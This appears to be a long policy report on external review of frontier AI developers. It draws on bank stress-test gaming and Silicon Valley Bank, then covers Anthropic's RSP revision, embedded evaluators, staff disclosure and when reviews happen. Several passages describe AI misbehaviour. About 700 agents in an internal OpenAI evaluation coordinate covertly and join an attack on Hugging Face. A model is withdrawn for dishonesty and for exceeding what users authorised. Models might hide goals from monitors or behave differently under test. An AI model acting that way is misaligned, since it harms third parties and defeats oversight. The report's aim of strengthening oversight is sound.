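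The researchers could not see the banks' models, so they reconstructed them from the published results, which gave each bank's projected loan losses by country. They used these results to estimate how each bank's losses responded to growth, unemployment and inflation. They could then feed the 2016 recession into a bank's 2014 model and compare the result with that of its 2016 model.

Across 50 banks, those whose projected losses would have risen most because of the new recession scenario also made the model changes that lowered them most. Each year's models projected lower losses on that year's test than the other year's models would have. Honest improvements to the models would be unlikely to favour the banks in both years.

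*How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) estimates that total projected losses in the 2016 stress test would have been about 28 per cent higher if banks had kept their 2014 models. For the ten banks that benefited most, the model changes were worth an average of 15 per cent of their core capital. The 2016 test had no pass mark, but supervisors used the results when they set the next year's capital requirements, which seems to have given banks enough incentive to change their models.

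Investors reacted as if the loans had not become safer. Share prices and the cost of insuring against a bank's default both rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced their projected losses. If investors had believed the loans were safer, that insurance should have become cheaper. They seem to have expected regulators to demand less capital, which would leave more money for shareholders and less protection for the banks' lenders.

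The reconstructed models are approximations, and some of the changes may have reflected real differences in the banks' loans. The pattern remained, though, after Niepmann and Stebunovs adjusted for the riskiness of each bank's portfolio. The models' overall accuracy stayed about the same. Models tended to improve at banks with thin capital and get worse at stronger banks, perhaps because supervisors were watching the weaker banks more closely. A reviewer of AI systems who relaxed after a few good reports from a developer might see a similar decline.

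### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank held many long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. It had internal limits on this risk. After the bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed the failure and blamed the bank's managers, its board and the Federal Reserve's own supervisors.

The bank had exceeded its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve, it dealt with the breach in April 2022 by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money there, without managing the risk itself. Over the same period, it removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

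A simplified example shows why the assumption mattered. Suppose a bank has a $2 million limit on its loss from a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, and its securities would lose $5 million. Cheap deposits offset part of that loss, because they become more valuable to the bank when other borrowing costs more. If the bank assumes that depositors will stay for two years, the offset might be $1.8 million, which leaves a loss of $3.2 million and puts the bank over its limit. If it assumes four years, the offset doubles to $3.6 million and the loss falls to $1.4 million, so the bank is within its limit with the same securities.

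On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The assumption about deposits had made the bank look safer than it was, though it did not cause the run by itself.

This case is closer to an AI safety framework than the German and US studies are, because the bank had set the limits itself. It is also a warning about relying on disclosure. An internal Federal Reserve report for the last quarter of 2021 had already noted that the bank was in breach of its own limits, but supervisors did not act forcefully enough. An AI reviewer would need a rule for what happens when a developer changes its method after a bad result, because noticing the change may not be enough.

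### Anthropic's account of its own thresholds

Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has given the most direct account of this kind of pressure at an AI company. The old policy had two high thresholds, one for helping with weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and the other for dramatically accelerating AI research. The company's leaders thought its models might well cross them within two years. People at Anthropic generally understood that if a model crossed either one, the company would have to protect it from theft by state-backed attackers.

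Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models severely enough to have a similar effect. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that declaring a threshold crossed could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

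Karnofsky had been pushing for about a year to change the policy, and evidence that it distorted judgment supported his case. But few employees would invent an account that made their employer's risk assessments look less reliable. He was well placed to notice the pressure, but he is not the best judge of whether it affected the results, because people under such pressure may still think their estimates are reasonable, as the German bankers may have.

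Anthropic had imposed this rule on itself and no outside body had a veto, so the company could relieve the pressure by rewriting its policy, which it did. Under a veto, a developer could not change the rule and would instead be under pressure to interpret the evidence favorably. But a veto might also reduce the disadvantage of declaring a threshold crossed. Karnofsky objected to pausing partly because other companies would carry on, and a veto that covered all the leading developers would hold them to the same rule. Even then, the first company to report a dangerous result could lose months to a competitor whose model was still below the threshold.

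Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, partly agree with Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. They disliked the decision at first, but conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping a promise the company would not follow. The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to reach a threshold. Williams and Freund argue that relying on this clause would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot.

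They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, because pausing is expensive. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable but defends the release would not provoke the same reaction as a pause. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

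Harsher critics say that Anthropic removed the commitment to pause but left the bias toward milder readings in place. They are partly right, because an alarming risk report could still worry customers and attract regulators, but the company has less reason to choose the milder reading if no pause follows. A government could not copy this remedy without giving up its veto, although it could make the response to a borderline result less severe than a full stop.

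### When developers act on bad results

Anthropic did accept an unwelcome conclusion in May 2025, when it resolved a borderline result in favour of caution and activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after further work that included a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

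This decision may have been easier than the later ones because declaring had milder consequences. The ASL-3 protections took a lot of work across the company, and the filters sometimes blocked legitimate customers, but Anthropic could build the protections and keep selling the model. Karnofsky thinks such requirements work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and he believes this one made the company's models harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been. The higher thresholds required protections that he thought no fast-moving company could build in time. Similarly, in the numerical example of a launch, the developer looked for a danger that would cost it 30 to fix but avoided learning of one that would cost it 60.

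A simpler explanation is that the 2025 models were close to the ASL-3 threshold and later ones had not reached the higher thresholds. Cost also doesn't explain why Anthropic held back Mythos in 2026 over its cybersecurity risks. Williams and Freund note that the policy Anthropic adopted that February had dropped its references to cyber operations. The policy therefore had no threshold that required the company to act. Managers may have feared the harm, or the blame for it, more than the lost sales. They could also decide how long the restriction would last, which they could not do under a veto.

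These explanations are hard to separate because no developer has assessed the same model under two different rules, as the German banks did with the same borrowers. The February 2026 revision made it less burdensome for Anthropic to declare a threshold crossed, so Anthropic should have reported more frankly afterwards if that burden had been holding it back. But its models were improving at the same time, so a more worrying report after the revision could just reflect a more dangerous model.

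A reviewer could set up a better comparison by giving two groups of outside specialists the same borderline results, without identifying the company that produced them. The reviewer would tell one group that a finding of danger would stop the launch, and the other that it would lead only to more tests. If the first group found danger less often, the difference would measure how much the consequence affected their judgment. The effect would probably be greater on company staff, who have more at stake than outsiders.

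### Reporting the best of five tests

A developer can also make a dangerous model look safe by choosing which result to report. Suppose each test set-up (a combination of instructions, tools and scoring) has a 30 per cent chance of missing the danger. The developer tries five set-ups and reports the most reassuring result. If the set-ups are independent, the chance that all five detect the danger is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. The dangerous model therefore passes about 83 per cent of the time, even though the developer accurately reports a real test.

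To see how much the reviewer can learn from a pass, suppose also that one model in five is dangerous and that each set-up wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models.

| What counts as a pass | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set-up, chosen in advance | 30% | 95% | 7% |
| The best of five | 83% | Almost 100% | 17% |
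| At least three of five | 16% | 99.9% | 4% |
| All five | 0.2% | 77% | Under 0.1% |

Before any testing, the reviewer would put the chance of danger at 20 per cent. If the developer runs five tests and reports only the best result, a pass should lower this only to 17 per cent, but a reviewer who believes that the developer ran a single test will lower it to 7 per cent. Reporting all five results is more useful than reporting a single test, but reporting only the best of five is less useful.

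Requiring three passes suits capability evaluations badly, although it looks attractive in the table. If one competent set-up brings out a dangerous ability, the model has that ability, and an attacker needs only the set-up that works. The exception is a faulty test, such as one whose answers the model saw during training. Requiring all five passes, however, would stop 23 per cent of safe models. A reviewer could instead require an investigation of every failure and allow the launch only if the developer showed that the test was faulty.

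In practice the set-ups will not be fully independent. If all five use much the same instructions, they will tend to miss the same dangers, and the chance of a false pass will be closer to 30 per cent than to 83. Staff would also probably search for faults in a test that gave an alarming result and accept a reassuring one without much checking, rather than plan to run five tests and hide four. They might find that a tool had crashed or that the scoring was too generous, correct the fault and run the test again. Each correction could be justified, but if staff stopped looking as soon as the model passed, the outcome would be much like reporting only the most reassuring of five results.

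### Signs of a shaded result

Results that repeatedly fall just below a threshold deserve a closer look. They are more likely to indicate shading under a veto than under bank capital rules. A bank saves a little capital each time it lowers a risk estimate, whatever the original estimate was. A developer gains most when the change moves a result across the threshold, so it has the strongest reason to shade results that are already close.

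Results can cluster just below the threshold because each new model tends to be more capable than the last and so comes closer to it. The chance that five or more of ten results fall in the top tenth of the range between zero and the threshold is about 1 in 600 only if results are spread evenly across that range. Adda and colleagues found no bunching just past the pass mark in drug trials even with thousands of results, and an AI reviewer would have far fewer. The reviewer would learn more from how the developer handled uncertainty. If staff always adopt the interpretation that keeps the model below the threshold, the reviewer can ask when they last chose one that put it above.

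Changes to the threshold may be easier to spot. Anthropic's old policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had promised to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund report that the new policy dropped this threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. They do not accuse Anthropic of changing the threshold to avoid a result, and they welcome its willingness to revise the policy. A reviewer would still want to know how the latest model compared with the old definition when the company replaced it, and the developer could report results against both definitions for at least one more model.

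The same approach works when a developer changes its assumptions after a bad result. Silicon Valley Bank's new view of its depositors might have been worth considering if the bank had adopted it before the breach and had evidence for it. A developer may also have a good reason to decide that its novice testers were too skilled, or that a task was too easy to represent a real attack. The reviewer can ask when the assumption changed and what the result was under the old one. Niepmann and Stebunovs had to reconstruct the banks' old models to make that comparison, but an AI developer could rerun last year's test.

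Comparing the file with what the company tells other people may also help. The German banks' interest rates reflected risk more realistically than the estimates the banks sent to supervisors. An AI company's sales staff might tell drug companies that a model can plan laboratory work almost unaided, while its safety staff tell the reviewer that the model gives biologists little practical help. Sales claims are often exaggerated, and the two groups may be describing different tasks. But the company should be able to explain the difference, preferably with tests that both groups accept.

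## What staff tell the reviewer

A developer's employees often know things that are never recorded, such as which test the team cut short or which result surprised the test's designer. A reviewer who can question them can fill gaps in the records and check favourable interpretations of close results. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). But employees who speak frankly take a risk, and its size depends on who else will hear what they say, whether the reviewer can publish it, and what the reviewer can do about it.

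### Examiners who work inside the bank

Bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to catch risks before they hurt the public. Anthropic cited this practice in October 2026 when it let in a team from METR, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company acknowledged the comparison is imperfect.

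One difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners, negotiate what they may see or decide when they leave. Another is that the examiners mostly keep what they learn confidential. US courts recognise a bank examination privilege, which lets a regulator withhold many of its exchanges with a bank from people who are suing. The courts reason that supervision depends on frank conversation, and that bankers and examiners would be more guarded if outsiders could read what they said.

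Confidentiality plausibly makes bankers more candid with supervisors, but that argument rests on incentives and is hard to test because researchers cannot see the conversations. The harm to public scrutiny is easier to see. An internal Federal Reserve report had noted that Silicon Valley Bank breached its own limits, but neither depositors nor anyone who might have asked why supervisors were not acting more forcefully could read it. If secrecy did make the bankers more candid, supervisors made too little use of what they learned.

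Bank examiners have power over banks and keep their findings confidential. The evaluators who entered AI companies in late 2026 have no power over releases, but most can publish at least some of their findings. A reviewer with a veto might have both power and the freedom to publish, and neither group's experience shows how staff would respond to such a reviewer.

### Anthropic's terms with METR

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

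Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak the architecture, although Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An employee with a concern can therefore work out most of what she may say beforehand, and doesn't need to ask a manager whether she can tell METR that a test was too easy.

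Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered. METR's review team works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its work. Anthropic wants this separation to protect its secrets, but the separation may also reassure staff, because fewer people will hear what they said.

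The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Encouraging staff to share information is weaker than allowing private interviews, because managers could still be present.

The companies' opening position seems to have been much stricter. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams work. Observers might prevent the theft of trade secrets, but few engineers would criticise a launch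 in front of them.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A biologist at Anthropic who doubted that chapter might naturally take her doubts to SecureBio, which could not publish them without the company's consent. She could also go to METR, if she knew that the two evaluators had different rights.

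### OpenAI's terms with four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; METR; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which makes tools for examining what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI says these resources include discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work.

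Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the most informative about conversations between reviewers and employees. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI decides which employees they may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

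*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

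Transluce will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, but Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. Although Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, the complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's management can read them.

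The other two agreements say less about staff. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within the access agreed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. An engineer might talk quite freely to a contractor who has come to help, but the public would learn less from those conversations.

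| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk staff | Agreed claims, models and periods | A few models, selected evaluations and records |
| Conversations with staff | Company encourages staff to share | Staff whom OpenAI selects; others only once OpenAI is involved | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
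| Grounds for withholding | Customer data, legal privilege, architecture | Technical difficulty, security, intellectual property | OpenAI decides on requests beyond the agreed access |
| Publication | Company cannot block it | Own conclusions, with the special rule on staff remarks | Own report, but nothing on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may criticise them | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce may say if its conclusions suffered |
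| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Nothing in the announced terms lets an evaluator delay a launch. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the board committee, but cannot make either act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

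Critics have focused on assessors' access to staff and internal communications. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not yet approved and request company statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement breaks Altman's promise but is still glad of it, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

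On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale's researchers had warned the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. The project has barely begun, so their warning is still a prediction.

### How the rules change what the evaluator hears

It matters who may start a conversation between staff and an evaluator. Suppose that 300 employees work on a model and five of them know that an important safety test went wrong. An evaluator who interviews 20 people at random has a 29 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be much lower even if nobody has hidden anything, because managers tend to recommend the people who know most about the official account of a project.

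If any employee may approach the evaluator, and each of the five has a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the evaluator has an 83 per cent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If the evaluator must involve the company before such a conversation, and this cuts each person's chance of coming forward to 5 per cent, the evaluator's chance of hearing about the test falls to 23 per cent. That is worse than interviewing 20 people at random. These figures assume that the five decide independently, but they probably share a manager and talk to one another, so they may all come forward or all stay away.

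A short list of approved employees also makes it easier to identify a source. If the evaluator has spoken to eight people, a manager who reads an unwelcome detail in the draft report has only eight possible sources to consider. Asking OpenAI to attest to a remark has a similar effect, because the company then learns that somebody made it.

The attestation rule exists for sensible reasons. Employees misremember things and can be unfair to colleagues, and a remark over lunch may contain a trade secret unrelated to safety. A careful evaluator would want to confirm a serious allegation before publishing it even without the rule. Under the rule, Apollo can use a conversation as a lead and look for proof in the training data or the logs, which should work well if an employee says that a monitor was switched off on a particular day.

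If a staff member tells Apollo that everyone on the team knew the test was too easy, the claim is harder to check because there may be no record of what the team knew. Apollo would then need OpenAI to confirm something that embarrasses the company. If OpenAI refused, the refusal would at least be public, but readers would not know what it had refused to confirm.

If the evaluator had access to Slack, employees would not have to come forward, because the evaluator could read disagreements as they happened. But staff would know this and could have awkward discussions in person instead, so the evaluator may learn a lot in the first month and less after that.

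How long the reviewer stays may matter as much as the formal rules, because staff confide in people they trust, and six weeks is a short time to build trust. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter. An employee who said nothing about one model could still go to a permanent evaluator with worries about the next.

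### Evaluators who hold back

A worried employee also has to trust the evaluator to pass the warning on. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examine its internal records. The work was planned for two days but took six, spread over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

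According to The Indian Express, METR and Redwood later said that OpenAI had redacted non-public information from their report, and that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their decisions on drafting and redaction.

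They deserve credit for saying so, and their motive was respectable, since a harsh report that prevented the next investigation might do more harm than good. But the same consideration applies to every evaluator who depends on an invitation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A reviewer appointed by law would have less reason to soften a report, because the company could not refuse to let the reviewer return.

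### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, gives both accounts.

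The three say they were given different reasons for their dismissal. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

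OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. The leader added that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a letter the three had sent to its safety leadership, in which they urged it to keep working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

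The public evidence isn't enough for anyone outside the company to decide between these accounts. Both could be partly right, because an employee can break an information rule while telling an evaluator something useful. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. In such cases, an employee and her manager may sincerely disagree about whether she was helping an evaluator or leaking.

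The former employees also said that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their remaining colleagues. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. This evidence comes from people in a dispute with the company, although they are better placed than most to hear from worried colleagues. Before the dismissals, staff had been fairly willing to speak publicly. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. But signing a letter with a thousand others is much safer than telling an evaluator something that only a few people know.

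An evaluator could check whether staff have become reluctant to speak by counting how many employees approach it unprompted each month and seeing whether the number falls after a dismissal. A fall could also mean that staff have less to report because things are going well. The evaluator cannot use this method if the company chooses whom the evaluator meets.

The dismissals could discourage OpenAI's staff from speaking openly even if the company did nothing wrong. If it dismissed the three for good reasons that it cannot disclose, their colleagues still have to guess what they may share. A short written list of what employees may not share, such as Anthropic's excluded categories, would reduce the guessing. Staff would still need legal protection for whistleblowers, because the list would not protect them from a manager who wanted a pretext to punish them.

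### Whether staff would talk to a reviewer with a veto

A veto would give employees a better reason to speak to the reviewer. At present, an employee may take a risk to tell the reviewer about a danger, and the company may read the reviewer's report and launch anyway. If the reviewer could stop the launch, speaking up might prevent the harm.

But she would also have more to lose. Her remark might delay a product that hundreds of colleagues had worked on, and they would want to know who had made the remark. The company would have more reason to prepare staff for interviews and keep the list of approved interviewees short. Anthropic agreed to generous terms with METR, which could embarrass the company but not stop it, and might have bargained harder if METR had held a veto.

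These effects could work against each other, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose an employee values stopping a dangerous launch at 100 and would regret stopping a safe one by 40. If she is 70 per cent sure that the model is dangerous, stopping the launch is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 58 to her. If telling an evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the launch without a veto and a 50 per cent chance with one, speaking is worth 5.8 without the veto and 29 with it. If she puts the risk to her career at 10, she will keep quiet without the veto and speak with it, unless the veto also raises that risk above 29.

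For an employee who is only 20 per cent sure that the model is unsafe, stopping the launch is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40 = −12, because the model is probably safe. If talking her doubt through with an expert is worth 3 to her, and we ignore any risk to her career, she gains 1.8 by speaking up when the evaluator has no veto but loses 3 when it has one. The veto therefore discourages her from speaking up, although it encourages her more confident colleague to do so.

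A reviewer needs to hear tentative doubts as well as firm accusations. Five tentative doubts from people in different teams may reveal more than one firm accusation, and a doubt is easier to investigate early. The friendly-board model predicts a similar loss of information, because the chief executive stops confiding in a board that is too ready to overrule him.

This result assumes that a remark leads straight to a refusal. If the reviewer can only order another test in response, a mistaken doubt delays the launch by a few days instead of preventing it, and the cautious employee has much less to regret. The reviewer would also not need to publish or attribute the remark, because the new test would supply the evidence. A manager might still guess from an oddly specific request which employee prompted it, so the reviewer should ask for several tests at once.

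## When decisions are taken: choices made before the review begins

Ordering another test helps only if the result can still change what the developer does. Most proposals for reviewing AI models would start the review shortly before public release, when the developer has already trained the model, built its safeguards and perhaps used it for months. The June 2026 executive order asks developers to provide models up to 30 days before release. In July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested the same period for reviews by a new standards body that developers would fund. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would submit models voluntarily at first and later have to pass an assessment before deploying them in the United States.

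### What a release review leaves to the developer

A month before release, a reviewer can still ask for stronger filters or a smaller group of customers, but it is too late to ask for different training data or for better protection against theft during the months the model has already spent on the company's servers. METR points out that training is harder to undo than release or internal use. Even after a company switches a model off, somebody can steal it as long as the company keeps a copy.

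The developer will also have classified the model before the review begins. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models with "High" capability to have adequate safeguards before deployment, and models with "Critical" capability to have them during development as well. OpenAI therefore has to choose the rating while it is still developing the model, and a lower rating means fewer precautions during that work. A reviewer who changes the rating at release cannot add precautions to work that is already finished.

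Customers with early access can also narrow the reviewer's choices. If a developer lets a few large companies preview a model, those companies may build products on it, which would give them their own reasons to want it approved.

The largest gap is internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study for Apollo Research, that companies may use some of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for the systems' entire time in service. Automating a company's own research could be worth more than selling access to the model, and secrecy would keep rivals from learning about it. Systems kept internal would never undergo a review tied to release.

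Legal wording might not be the main obstacle. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them, "deployment" could be read to include internal use. But companies read their duties more narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet laws in California and the EU, covers externally released models and covers internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

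Outsiders can't tell how much this leaves out. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* cites an Axios report from November that some unreleased models at leading companies are far more capable than the public ones. Axios relied on unnamed sources and gave no measurements.

### Why a late refusal costs more

An invented example shows how the timing of a review can decide its outcome. Suppose a launch would earn a developer 100, training the model costs 60, and releasing a dangerous model would do 500 of harm to other people. A refusal is final, and the reviewer refuses only if the expected harm exceeds what the refusal costs the developer.

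| When the reviewer decides | Already spent | Cost of a refusal | Refuses if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 40 | 8% |
| Halfway through training | 30 | 70 | 14% |
| After training | 60 | 100 | 20% |
| After promising customers a date, with 15 in compensation if it slips | 60 | 115 | 23% |

Before training, a refusal loses the 100 but saves the 60. Afterwards the 60 has gone whatever the reviewer decides.

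Suppose also that one model in 20 of this kind is dangerous, and that tests on this model will put the chance at 15 per cent. A reviewer who decides before training knows only the 5 per cent figure and lets the run start. A reviewer who decides at release knows the 15 per cent figure but also approves, because the expected harm of 75 is less than the loss of 100 from refusing. A reviewer who had the same test result halfway through training would have refused, because refusing then would lose only 70. Neither of the first two reviewers made a mistake, since the first had too little evidence to refuse and the second would have lost too much by refusing.

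A reviewer could ignore the developer's losses from a refusal, but the company, its customers and its investors would tell the government about them. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. A refusal just before such an offering would be especially expensive. A developer that doubts it will pass therefore gains by spending money and making promises before the review.

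The example overstates the loss if the developer can reuse what it has trained. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later members of the GPT-6 family. If the developer in the example could recover 40 of its 60 in this way, the loss from a refusal after training would fall from 100 to 60, and the reviewer would refuse at 15 per cent.

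OpenAI made this decision itself, and Altman described it as part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. It shows that a developer can accept a late refusal when the product is also commercially weak. Accepting one would be harder if customers loved the model but a reviewer distrusted it.

### What happened before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, using several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. The attack happened during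 internal testing rather than a public launch.

OpenAI had chosen earlier what to monitor. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on internal deployments of its leading models and on its main reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored all training and use of models with tools. That seems to have allowed an evaluation like the one in July to receive less attention. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model use it monitors, so a developer saves money by monitoring less.

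After the attack, OpenAI paused research-cluster workloads that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each one before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. A release reviewer examining Astra later would have seen the stronger precautions but had no say in the weaker ones that came before.

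Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a model's final version could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argues that such tests are insufficient in general, because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, many depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and the finished model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

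The second reason fits the Hugging Face attack best. OpenAI had made its GPT-5.6 models available to vetted organisations in June, so it had already made a release decision about at least one of the models in the evaluation. Testing that model earlier might not have helped if the testers had used a secure environment and OpenAI had then run the July evaluation in a less secure one. The reviewer would also have needed to examine the July environment.

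Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a stronger case about timing, based on models that covertly pursue their own goals. A model might show this tendency openly halfway through training and conceal it by the end. The developer could cause the change by accident. If staff respond to alarming statements in a model's written reasoning by training it on more acceptable reasoning, the statements may disappear while the tendency remains. Each correction would look sensible, and the final tests would reveal little wrong.

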